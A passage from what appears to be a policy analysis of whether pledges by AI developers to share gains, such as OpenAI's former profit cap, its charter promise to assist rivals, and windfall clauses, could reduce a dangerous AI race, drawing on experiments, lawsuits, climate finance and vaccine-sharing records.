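When promises are enforced, players can also pay each other to hold back. In Andreoni and Varian's *Preplay Contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (1999), players could make binding offers before each game to pay the other for cooperating. Cooperation rose from about a quarter of choices to about half. In a similar experiment by Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2007), people cooperated less than a fifth of the time without such offers and between about 43% and 68% of the time with them, depending on the game. Mutual cooperation was most likely when both players offered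 the same amount.

These experiments support pledges that reward restraint, especially if rivals make matching ones. They also avoided the difficulty that Jackson and Wilkie identified, because players could pay only for each other's choices. A large share of choices were still uncooperative, even though the players had two advantages that real developers would lack. The payments were certain, and the experimenter could see exactly who had cooperated.

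An experiment by Abbink (2019) is closer to a race. Two players can spend money on weapons in every round, and the one with more weapons can pay to attack, which destroys almost all of the other's ability to earn and to strike back. When the players could also trade for mutual benefit, attacks became less likely, but the players didn't necessarily spend less on weapons. A stake in a rival's prosperity may thus make people less willing to ruin the rival without making them stop racing. The players gained from trade during the contest, so the result is more relevant to cross-holdings and shared technology than to a promise to pay the loser afterwards.

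### From small games to a single winner

No published experiment on an AI race, with people or with AI models as players, appears to have let competitors pledge a share of the prize. Researchers could test such pledges by adapting the race game that Fernández Domingos and Han used. Players could promise part of the prize before the start, and the experimenter could enforce the promises in only some games. If laggards chose the unsafe option less often only when promises were enforced, their distrust of the winner would be the main obstacle. If they chose it just as often even with enforcement, the prize gap would matter less than the race model assumes.

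Until someone runs such a test, the case for pledges has to rest on experiments that differ from an AI race in several ways. For the results on promises, the least troubling difference is that the players had no future dealings with each other. They were mostly anonymous strangers, so those who kept their word weren't doing it to protect a reputation.

The results on reputation are harder to apply to an AI race if the winner would no longer need anyone's cooperation. Cebul and colleagues give two reasons why a good record makes a state's assurance believable. A state that wants others to give way again has an incentive not to exploit them now, and past restraint suggests that its aims are limited. Such a winner would lose that incentive, and its earlier restraint might be a poor guide to its aims.

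Organisations may be more or less likely than individuals to keep a promise, because a board can block a payment that its chief executive feels honour-bound to make, or stop a chief executive from breaking a contract. Experienced officials may also be less trusting than the public. Cebul and colleagues cite research that finds elites more patient and better at anticipating what an opponent will do, which should make them quicker to see why a winner might not pay. The researchers' own results were similar among respondents who more closely resembled policy-makers, though these people were still answering a survey about an imaginary crisis.

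Stakes can also affect the two sides differently. A laggard that could lose its independence might demand far more certainty than a student who could lose a few dollars, while the winner, with trillions of dollars at stake, would have a strong incentive to find fault with the agreement. Cooperation on a game show is weak evidence of how either side would behave.

The hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment is a winner that becomes more powerful than whoever enforces the rules. In the experiments with binding payments, the experimenter holds the money and stays in charge after the game. A more realistic test would let the winner spend part of its prize to cancel the contract, and would tell the other player about this option before the race began. Binding offers might then persuade far fewer people to hold back than they did in the side-payment experiments.

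## Have sharing pledges been kept when they became expensive?

Some developers and governments promised to share gains when this cost them little, and later had to decide whether to keep the promise when it cost more. Their decisions are useful evidence because the sums were far larger than any experimenter could offer. OpenAI's case is the closest to a sharing pledge in an AI race. In 2019 OpenAI promised a nonprofit everything it earned above a very high limit, and in 2025 it abolished the limit.

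### A cap on investors' returns

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. Within a few years they wanted billions of dollars for computing power, more than they thought donors would give. OpenAI (2019) therefore announced a for-profit subsidiary whose investors and employees could earn only a limited return. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their stake, and anything above the limits would belong to the nonprofit. The company expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and employees. It also kept the right to "update our implementation as the world changes".

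OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each investor and never published them all. Some became public through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders. The *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the limits on Microsoft's three main investments:

| Date | Investment | Most that Microsoft could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
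| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 |

The multiples fell over time, as OpenAI had said they would. But the last cap was set to rise 20% a year, which would have weakened the pledge even if nobody had abolished it. At that rate, a cap doubles in about four years, and a $60 billion cap reaches $2.3 trillion after 20 years. The longer OpenAI took to earn its profits, the smaller the nonprofit's share would have been.

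According to the same court order, the subsidiary's overall cap was "north of $250 billion". The nonprofit would share in the remaining returns only after investors and employees had received that much.

### How the old and new terms divide the gains

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a recapitalisation that replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft holds roughly 27%, and employees and other investors hold 47%. The foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

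The table compares what the nonprofit would get from a payout to OpenAI's owners under a total cap of $250 billion with what it would get from its 26% stake. It leaves out the warrant, any new shares and the ordinary stake, reportedly about 2%, that the nonprofit held before.

| Sum to divide | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Foundation's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
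| $338 billion | $88 billion | $88 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.75 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The foundation does better than it would have under the cap if the company is moderately successful, and much worse if it is enormously successful. The point at which both arrangements pay the same may be higher than $338 billion, since later investors negotiated their own caps. If all the caps totaled $1 trillion, that point would be about $1.35 trillion, and the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion of the $5 trillion under those caps.

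The warrant makes up only part of the difference. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* cites a report that the warrant could give the foundation extra shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company reached a value of $5 trillion. Even another $500 billion would bring the foundation's total to $1.8 trillion, well under half of what it would have received under the $250 billion cap.

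Very large gains matter most to a race, because they are what rivals hope to win. In the main case of the race model, with d at 0.2, a fully trusted pledge of 95% by both firms would cut the risk of disaster from 22.9% to 1.5%, while a pledge of 26% would cut it only to 18.2%. This comparison overstates the old cap's effect, since no major rival had made a similar promise and the money would have gone to OpenAI's own nonprofit. But the cap was the only pledge by a leading developer large enough to make much difference in the model, and OpenAI gave up the part that would have made that difference.

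### Why OpenAI dropped the cap

In May 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would remove the caps. He wrote that they had "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but no longer did now that there were many successful AGI companies.

OpenAI also had to compete for money. It told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of its nonprofit governance, Obsolete reported. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, its lawyers argued that it had to restructure to keep up with Google DeepMind in an expensive race, according to The Decoder (2026).

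The company presented the change as good for the nonprofit too. Taylor (2025), the board's chair, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the foundation now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The foundation promised to spend an initial $25 billion on curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. The argument has some merit, because under the cap the nonprofit might have waited decades for money that never came, whereas it now owns shares with a market value. The third view of sharing pledges favours this kind of early transfer, though here the recipient is a charity rather than a competitor.

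Critics reply that the foundation sold its claim too cheaply. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likens the outcome to talking a mugger down to half of your money. Obsolete describes a scenario, based on the economist Anton Korinek's assumptions, in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. Under the old caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that and the nonprofit would have received the overwhelming majority. Microsoft's new 27% stake would be worth about $8.3 trillion.

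The economist Luigi Zingales doubted that OpenAI needed the change, because a limit of 100 times the investment hardly discourages investors, but that limit applied to the first round. Microsoft's later investments were limited to six times the stake, a return an investor could imagine reaching. Obsolete argues more persuasively that investors would have had little reason to fight a cap unless they thought the company might do extraordinarily well, because otherwise the cap costs them nothing.

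O'Keefe and colleagues worried that investors would avoid a firm that pledged its windfall, and OpenAI's experience supports this concern. It also suggests that competition can end a pledge well before anyone wins the race. OpenAI capped its investors' returns when it thought it might face little competition, then removed the cap once it had rivals whose behaviour the cap might have influenced.

OpenAI has since put more weight on government action. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) says it will work with policymakers on plans that include public wealth funds and tax changes. A tax on every developer wouldn't put a generous firm at a disadvantage in raising money, but legislators would have to pass it, and a foreign rival's government might not pass one.

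### What the attorneys general could demand

OpenAI couldn't restructure entirely as it liked, because the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in those states. Its first plan, from December 2024, would have turned the nonprofit into a separate charity with no control over the business. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the plan, estimates that the nonprofit would have received 9% to 19% of the company. In October 2025, the nonprofit received 26% and kept some control.

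Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, acted as the legal representative of the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit, who are "all of humanity" according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She hired a financial adviser to judge whether the nonprofit was getting a fair deal.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, OpenAI's foundation appoints the company's directors, and a committee of the foundation can halt the release of an AI model. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before changing the company's mission or weakening the foundation's special voting rights. Either side can take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone.

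None of these conditions restores a cap or guarantees the foundation a fixed share of future profits. The attorneys general used their leverage mostly to protect safety and the foundation's control. That may have been a sensible choice for the public, but it meant that few of those whose consent OpenAI needed defended the sharing pledge. Investors wanted the caps removed, and Microsoft, which could have blocked the deal, received a stake worth $135 billion and new terms for its partnership.

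Not For Private Gain couldn't judge whether the price was fair because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the full terms of the warrant or the old caps. The foundation is supposed to stop a dangerous release, but it gets the extra shares only if the share price rises more than tenfold, so the group also fears that the warrant gives it a reason to favour speed.

OpenAI has since met at least one of the conditions with a deadline. It had a year to appoint a second director who would sit only on the foundation's board, and it named the safety researcher Paul Christiano about six weeks early. The critical *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the agreement, calls this the bare minimum, since nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Even so, a specific duty with a deadline and a public official to enforce it has been kept better than the open-ended promise of 2019.

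### The promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made another promise that bears more directly on racing, which was to "stop competing with and start assisting" any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI added that it was willing to merge with such a project even if its investors received nothing.

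In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) doesn't repeat OpenAI's promise to step aside. In the closest passage, he expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) reported this as the end of the promise.

OpenAI's charter, which contains the promise, was still on its website in June 2026, two months after the new principles appeared. The company also told both attorneys general that it would use the charter's principles to carry out its mission. Its agreement with California requires it to publish the charter, and the state's attorney general could go to court if OpenAI took it down.

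Making OpenAI act on the charter would be much harder. Not For Private Gain points out that the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding. The group has asked OpenAI to explain how the promise would work in practice. OpenAI's leaders describe competition more favorably than the charter does, writing in *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, that it drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

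OpenAI's promise to assist a rival therefore still stands, but it has not yet been tested. Stopping in 2018 would have meant redirecting a small research laboratory, while today it would mean telling shareholders to give up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars for a competitor's benefit. The wording also lets OpenAI decide whether a rival is close enough, safe enough and similar enough in its values, so it could decline to stop and assist without openly breaking its promise.

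### Who can enforce a promise to humanity?

Musk's lawsuit tested whether a private person could hold OpenAI to its early promises. He had given it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, and left its board in 2018. He sued as a donor in August 2024, though by then he also ran a competitor, xAI. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI had breached it by becoming a profit-seeking business.

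The evidence included private notes by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In September 2017, Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the other founders committed to staying with the nonprofit, and Altman and Brockman assured him that they wanted to. After a meeting that November, Brockman wrote that they couldn't say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A B corp is a type of for-profit company.) The notes illustrate how little a listener can learn from an assurance when the speaker needs the listener's money, but they don't prove that anyone deceived Musk, and no court has found that anyone did.

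Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers indicated in March 2025 that she might block the restructuring if the donations had created a trust, but that was difficult to prove. A law professor told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract can't stop a nonprofit from becoming a for-profit company.

The judge dismissed the claims that Musk had brought on the nonprofit's behalf because he lacked standing, as OpenAI (2026) noted in a court filing. But she let him sue over his own gifts. California once let only its attorney general enforce a charitable trust, but since 1964 its courts have also allowed people with a special interest in the trust to do so. The judge followed a modern trend that counts donors among those people. She also rejected the argument that Musk had lost this right by giving through intermediaries, because accepting it would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce,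 she wrote in a passage quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

The case ended in May 2026 without a decision on whether OpenAI had broken a promise. After three weeks of testimony, an advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

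The deadline for suing is a particular problem when a company abandons a pledge gradually, because a plaintiff who waits for a large departure may miss it, while one who sues over the first small departure may have little to show a judge. OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, licensed a model exclusively to Microsoft in 2020, raised more money in 2021 and 2023, and removed its caps on investors' returns in 2025. Musk complained publicly in September 2020 that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI, but he didn't sue until almost four years later.

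The rulings are discouraging for a rival that relies on a public pledge. Attorneys general can sue, and so may a donor who gave money for a specific purpose, but a competitor that slowed down because it trusted the pledge would be neither. It would need its own contract with the pledger or a public official willing to take a political risk on its behalf, and an American attorney general would be unlikely to do that for a Chinese laboratory.

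### Anthropic's founders and its promise to pause

Anthropic's October 2026 filing leaves the founders free to revoke their 80% pledges, so a founder who backed out would break no contract. Musk could at least argue about money he had already given, but a charity that only hopes for a gift has nothing to enforce. It is also too early to tell whether the founders will keep their pledges.

Competition threatens the Anthropic founders' pledges less than it threatened OpenAI's cap on investors' returns. The founders would give away their own shares, and outside investors would keep the full return on theirs, so Anthropic doesn't have to offer investors worse terms than its rivals do. The greater danger is that the founders will want the money for something else or change their minds about which causes deserve it. Because the pledges cover only the founders' shares, they also do little to slow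 a race. Most of the company's profits are unaffected, and a rival laboratory has no say over who receives the donations.

Competition did make a different Anthropic promise harder to keep. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause work on more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. In February 2026 it withdrew its commitments to pause unilaterally, reasoning that one company's pause would achieve little if its competitors carried on.

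Anthropic's promise was one of restraint, which Gan's model suggests is less stable than a binding promise to share. But Anthropic dropped it for much the same reason that OpenAI dropped the caps. Each company had accepted a limit that its competitors hadn't, and each withdrew when the competition grew stronger. An assurance contract would remove that reason for withdrawing, because it binds nobody until everyone has signed.

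### What the United States and China have offered

Governments have so far promised much less. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and said that China would share its experience and products, especially with developing countries. The same week President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to applications, to allies and partners.

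The American programme is a plan to sell technology. Buyers may benefit a great deal, but the order includes no promise to share profits with them. China's offer sounds more generous but is just as vague about amounts. Neither government set a sum or a date in these announcements, so nobody can say what share of their offers they have delivered.

The most substantial sharing has come from companies. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released powerful models that anyone can download and run, and Americans use them too. These releases help the companies win users and influence, so they are weak evidence that the companies or the Chinese government would share something they would rather keep. The United States has approved large sales of advanced chips to firms in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which gives those countries computing power now but leaves the United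 States in control of future supplies.

Neither the United States nor China was addressing the other. Promising products to developing countries may win China friends, but it doesn't reduce what the United States would lose if China won the race.

### Climate finance and vaccines

At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, developed countries set a goal of providing and raising $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, and linked it to meaningful action by the recipients to reduce emissions. Like a sharing pledge, the goal was meant to make restraint more acceptable to others, and the largest payments fell due a decade later.

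The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members include most of the donors, put the total at $83.3 billion in 2020 and $89.6 billion in 2021. The total passed the target in 2022, two years late, when it reached $115.9 billion.

On these figures the donors did better than a cynic would expect, since no court could have made them pay. But the sum was only about 0.2% of their combined national income. More than two thirds of the public money in 2022 was loans, which the OECD counts at face value even though the recipients have to repay them. Oxfam estimated that the true value of that year's support was no more than $35 billion. Governments also never agreed how much each of them owed towards the collective goal, so any one of them could pay little and blame the others for the shortfall.

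Promises to share COVID-19 vaccines became hard to keep much sooner. COVAX, the international scheme for supplying poorer countries, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not deliver its billionth until mid-January 2022. It relied heavily on a manufacturer in India, and in spring 2021 the Indian government held back exports to deal with a severe wave of infections at home. Wealthy countries had meanwhile bought far more doses than they needed and kept most of them until their own people had been vaccinated.

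Deliveries rose once the donors had a surplus. COVAX had supplied almost two billion vaccine doses by the time it closed at the end of 2023. The United States had promised to donate 1.1 billion doses but delivered roughly 690 million, partly because demand had fallen by then. Some donations came too late to be useful, and in December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mainly because the doses were about to expire.

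The vaccine promises failed people who needed protection in the summer of 2021, even though a simple total of doses would make them look largely kept. Similarly, the winner of an AI race might share its technology generously once it had moved on to something better, but a rival that had feared for its security in the meantime would have gained little from the promise.

### What kept promises have in common

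The governments and companies in these cases mostly kept promises that cost them little by the time payment was due. Donors gave vaccines when they had too many, and climate finance took a tiny part of national income. This somewhat supports the idea that a very rich winner would find it easy to share. But a large pledge would cost far more than either, and OpenAI abandoned its profit cap before any windfall had arrived.

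The beneficiaries also did better when someone could withhold something the promiser wanted. OpenAI needed the attorneys general not to oppose its restructuring, and they obtained a bigger stake for the nonprofit and a say over safety. Developing countries had much less to bargain with over climate finance, and almost nothing over vaccines. The nuclear powers' promise to negotiate disarmament has the same weakness. An AI developer that had won the race might no longer need anyone's permission, so the attorneys general's success is a better guide to what is possible before a developer wins than afterward.

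Exact terms seem to help, though less than leverage does. A target of $100 billion by 2020 gave campaigners and journalists something to measure, and the donors eventually reached it. OpenAI's assist promise has no measurable trigger, and the company has never had to choose whether to keep it. The caps were exact, but they were set in private contracts, so the people they were meant to benefit had no part in negotiating the change.

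A rival could try to use this record to estimate how much of a pledge will be kept. If OpenAI had $5 trillion to divide, the foundation's 26% would be about 27% of what it would have received under the $250 billion cap. A rival that expected every pledge to shrink to 27% of its original value would treat a promise of half the prize as a promise of about 14%. In the race model, with d at 0.2, the risk of disaster would then fall only from 22.9% to 20.5%. If the rival instead expected 83% of the pledge to be kept, the share that climate donors delivered in the first year, the risk would fall to 15.1%.

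The gap between those results shows that such a small set of cases can't settle much. The cases aren't a random sample either. Lawsuits and campaigns draw attention to promises that people think a company has broken, while a firm that pays what it owes rarely makes the news. That would make the record look worse than it is. On the other hand, the most expensive pledges, including those of Anthropic's founders, haven't come due, so they can't have failed yet. None of these cases involved a winner beyond the reach of every court, voter and trading partner.

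## Can a rival check the trigger, the sum and the payment?

A rival that slows down because of a sharing pledge will want to know when the winner starts to owe something, how much it owes, whether it has paid and whether anyone has changed the terms. The winner controls most of the evidence. Even as business partners, OpenAI and Microsoft struggled to agree on how to tell when a promise had fallen due.

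### The AGI clause

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license only its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI's board decided that the company had built AGI, Microsoft would lose its rights to the technology. Willison (2026) points out in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that such a contract needs a more concrete definition than the one in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

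The companies added a financial test in 2023. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end once the board found that OpenAI's AI could earn the maximum profits its investors were due. Microsoft's part was $92 billion, the sum of its three caps. The board would be judging a forecast, since the AI didn't have to have earned the money yet, though Microsoft had to approve the method. The public learned of the test from a press report in December 2024. Microsoft's $92 billion target became public through court documents in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

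By 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that AGI was near. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed this as hype and said the real test would be whether the world economy grew by 10% a year. Fortune (2025) noted that Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even after AGI, so less would now depend on the declaration. A verdict confirming AGI would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue (Microsoft, 2025). It would also end Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. The companies didn't disclose the panel's members, its criteria or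 their definition of AGI, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*.

In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue through 2030, subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded from this phrase that the AGI clause was gone. The companies replaced a trigger they couldn't easily verify with a date and a maximum sum.

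A sharing pledge would give the winner of a race a reason to declare victory late or not at all, because it would start to owe money once it did. Microsoft needed protection against the opposite problem, a premature declaration, because OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI. A panel that only reviews the winner's own declaration might never have anything to review, so rivals would need the right to call on the panel themselves. The panel's members would also have to be able to test AI systems that the winner hadn't released.

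A contract may not be enough to secure that access even for an investor, and a competitor could expect less cooperation. Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology and had invested about $13 billion, but the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, reportedly complained for weeks that OpenAI wasn't meeting its obligations. The Decoder reports that OpenAI shared information selectively, which made it hard for Microsoft's teams to understand how OpenAI's models reasoned.

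### Profit as a trigger

A windfall clause is triggered by a level of profit, which avoids arguments about whether an AI is AGI. Two experts could look at the same AI and disagree completely about that. O'Keefe and colleagues would divide the profit in a firm's financial statements by an estimate of world output from a body such as the World Bank. Accountants and economists might dispute either figure by a few percent.

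However, a laboratory could build the decisive AI well before customers paid for it, and by the time its accounts showed a windfall, a rival might have lost any chance to respond. The 2023 test in the Microsoft contract dealt with this delay because it depended on what the AI could earn, but someone again had to judge whether the test was met.

O'Keefe and colleagues included a 1% rate for profits just below the windfall level partly so that firms would begin paying while the sums were small. Rivals could then see whether the calculation and the transfer worked. Early payments would also make it harder for a firm to argue in court that it never meant the clause to be binding.

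### How a winner can keep its profit small

A firm could try to book its profits in another company that hadn't signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent this by binding the parent company and adding up the profits of everything it owns. They also point out that a firm can't lawfully empty its accounts by paying dividends first, because it has to count a binding pledge as a debt before paying shareholders.

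They think a firm would gain nothing by selling its AI to an outsider, since the sale price would count as profit. This is true only if the price is fair. Suppose the AI is worth $3 trillion and the firm has pledged two thirds of its profits. If the firm keeps the AI, its shareholders get $1 trillion. If it sells the AI for $300 billion to a company its shareholders also own, they get $100 billion from the sale and $2.7 trillion through the buyer. A court might treat this as fraud, but somebody would first have to find out who owned the buyer and what the AI was worth.

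Reinvestment is harder to challenge because it can be legal and accurately reported. Suppose a firm has revenue of $4 trillion a year and running costs of $1 trillion, in a world economy of $268 trillion. If it spent nothing on expansion, it would report a profit of $3 trillion and owe about $88 billion a year under the illustrative windfall clause. Instead, it spends $2.8 trillion every year on computers that last five years, and uses them to develop AI for itself, so its revenue doesn't grow. Accountants spread the cost of each purchase over the five years.

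| Year | Cost of computers in the accounts | Reported profit | Owed under the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.56 trillion | $2.44 trillion | $21.7 billion |
| 2 | $1.12 trillion | $1.88 trillion | $16.1 billion |
| 3 | $1.68 trillion | $1.32 trillion | $10.5 billion |
| 4 | $2.24 trillion | $0.76 trillion | $4.9 billion |
| 5 | $2.80 trillion | $0.20 trillion | $0 |

The firm's profit never reaches $2.68 trillion, where the 20% rate begins, and by the fifth year it is below the lowest threshold of $268 billion. The firm pays $53 billion over the five years instead of $441 billion, and it may have used the difference to build a lead that no rival can close. If it rented the computers instead of buying them, it could subtract the whole cost from its profit at once and owe nothing from the first year onward. In the race model of Bova and colleagues, a pledge of half the prize that shrank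 in the same proportion would cut the risk of disaster only from 22.9% to 21.9% (d = 0.2). If the winner paid in full, the risk would fall to 13.2%.

An auditor could confirm every figure in the table. But to call the spending an evasion, someone would have to show that the firm didn't need the computers, and AI developers have good reasons to buy many. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market filing disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves want a clause that leaves firms enough money to reinvest.

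Reported profit can also mislead when nobody is trying to evade anything. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 but reported a loss of about $80 billion. The loss arose because the company's rising share price increased the recorded cost of notes it had issued to investors. A pledge based on that period's profit would have paid nothing, despite the positive cash flow.

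Revenue is harder to reduce in this way. In the example, a pledge of 2.2% of revenue would bring in $88 billion a year no matter how much the firm reinvested. It would also take money from a firm that was barely covering its costs, which is one reason a developer might refuse to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues find market value promising too, because managers can't easily push it down without angering shareholders. Under a pledge based on market value, the firm could owe money in a year without profits, but it could pay in shares.

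### Gains that never reach the accounts

None of these measures directly records what a firm gains from an AI it keeps for itself. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI. A laboratory that succeeded at this could get far ahead of its rivals before it sold anything. Investors might bid up its shares, but only if they knew about the AI.

Outsiders could look for indirect signs, such as a company using much more computing power than its products seem to need. Inspectors inside the company could learn more by testing its internal models. They still couldn't tell how much the models were worth, so the contract would have to tie payment to something else, such as a list of tasks the models could perform.

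Power causes a deeper problem because it often has no price. Patell and Guest mention new weapons, devastating cyberattacks and covert influence over foreign politics as possible uses of powerful AI. If a winner could do these things, a rival might care more about them than about the winner's entire profit. But no one can hand over a fifth of the ability to disable another country's electricity grid. A pledge can cover power only by naming particular rights, such as a vote on how the winner uses its AI. Rivals could check whether they had been allowed to vote, but not always whether the winner had obeyed the result.

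### Did the money arrive, and under the original terms?

Payment is the easiest of the three to check if the money goes to the rival, because the rival can look at its own bank account. If the money goes to a charity, the rival has to rely on the charity's records. A winner could pay into a fund it controls, or donate access to its own AI and count it at the full retail price. It could also count loans at face value, as the climate donors did.

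O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several safeguards for the body that distributes the money. It could publish written reasons for important decisions, require two people to approve each transaction and reward whistleblowers. They also consider letting some or all members of the public sue over mismanagement. These safeguards would show where the money went after the winner paid it, but not whether the winner had paid enough.

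A rival can't detect a change to terms it has never seen. Willison had to reconstruct the history of the AGI clause from company announcements, archived web pages and press reports because the contract wasn't public. A sharing pledge could require advance notice of changes to its payment terms, like the notice OpenAI owes the California Attorney General before some changes to its governance. With notice alone, the rival would know it was about to lose something but couldn't prevent it. A contract with the rival would be safer, because the winner couldn't lawfully change it without the rival's consent.

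The winner could also reinterpret a pledge without changing its wording. The Decoder reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and will "define what that means" when the time comes. If a pledge's trigger were left undefined in this way, the winner could decide what it had promised after learning how much it would have to pay.

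### Who could do the checking?

An auditor can see bank records and contracts that a rival can't, but the firm usually chooses and pays the auditor. Rivals could insist on choosing one jointly. The auditor would also need instructions that go beyond ordinary accounting, since an ordinary audit would approve the reinvestment in the example.

Selling shares to the public forces a company to disclose more. Anthropic's filing let competitors read about its leases and its founders' freedom to revoke their pledges. OpenAI submitted its own filing confidentially in June 2026 and was still weighing the advantages of staying private (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). If a developer never listed, or bought back its shares after winning the race, a rival that relied on public accounts would have little information.

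Disclosure doesn't give outsiders the power to change what it reveals. Anthropic plans five classes of common stock and is offering the public only one (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Trustees could inspect confidential records and object to what they saw, but their power depends on the company's rules. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's founders and employees, acting together, can overrule its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission.

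With assets in escrow, the custodian can easily check whether a payment has arrived, but it still has to know whether one was due. If the contract leaves the trigger vague, the parties will still argue about that in front of the custodian.

### When the pledger is a state

A state that won the race would be harder to check than a firm. No outside auditor has authority over its books, its own officials produce the national income statistics, and it can classify its most important AI systems as military secrets. The gains a rival fears most would also be hard to measure because they would have no price.

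A state could obtain a firm's gains without either reporting a profit. Patell and Guest note that the American government has awarded AI contracts with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If a government required a winning firm to supply its best AI at cost, the firm would owe little under a windfall clause, while the government would gain most of the power.

Rival states have spies and satellites, which rival firms lack. Stafford and Trager argue that a country couldn't easily hide large-scale research, because it would have to hire people and acquire resources. They also think a leader could conceal its discoveries only by not turning them into products, which would be expensive. Both arguments would be weak once an AI did most of the research and the winner no longer needed to sell anything.

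### Deals that need less checking

Stafford and Trager propose that a leader share older discoveries with a laggard that stays out of the race, and they test how much observation this arrangement needs. In one extension of their model, the laggard can do research in secret. It might build transformative AI first if the research goes well, and if the research goes badly, it still receives the leader's discoveries and never falls further behind than it was at the start. But the laggard can't openly use what it finds, and an accident would reveal the research and end the deal.

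For some parameter values in the model, the laggard gains by cheating, so the leader foresees this and never agrees to share. For others, such as when transformative AI is likely to take a long time or when accidents are very likely or damaging, the laggard does better by keeping its word even though the leader can't watch it. In some cases, the laggard wouldn't cheat even if it could never be caught, because research costs money and it gets the leader's discoveries for free. Stafford and Trager suggest that the chance to cheat a little might even persuade some laggards to join a deal they would otherwise refuse.

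In the other extension, the laggard can't see whether the leader has discovered anything. The original deal then fails, because the laggard doesn't know when to expect a share. The two sides can instead agree that the leader will hand over one discovery every few periods, regardless of what its laboratories produce. The laggard only has to check that each transfer arrives on time. If one doesn't, the race resumes, so the leader still has a reason to share. This deal can hold if discoveries are neither too rare nor too frequent, their everyday benefits are moderate, and each one is unlikely to be the decisive breakthrough.

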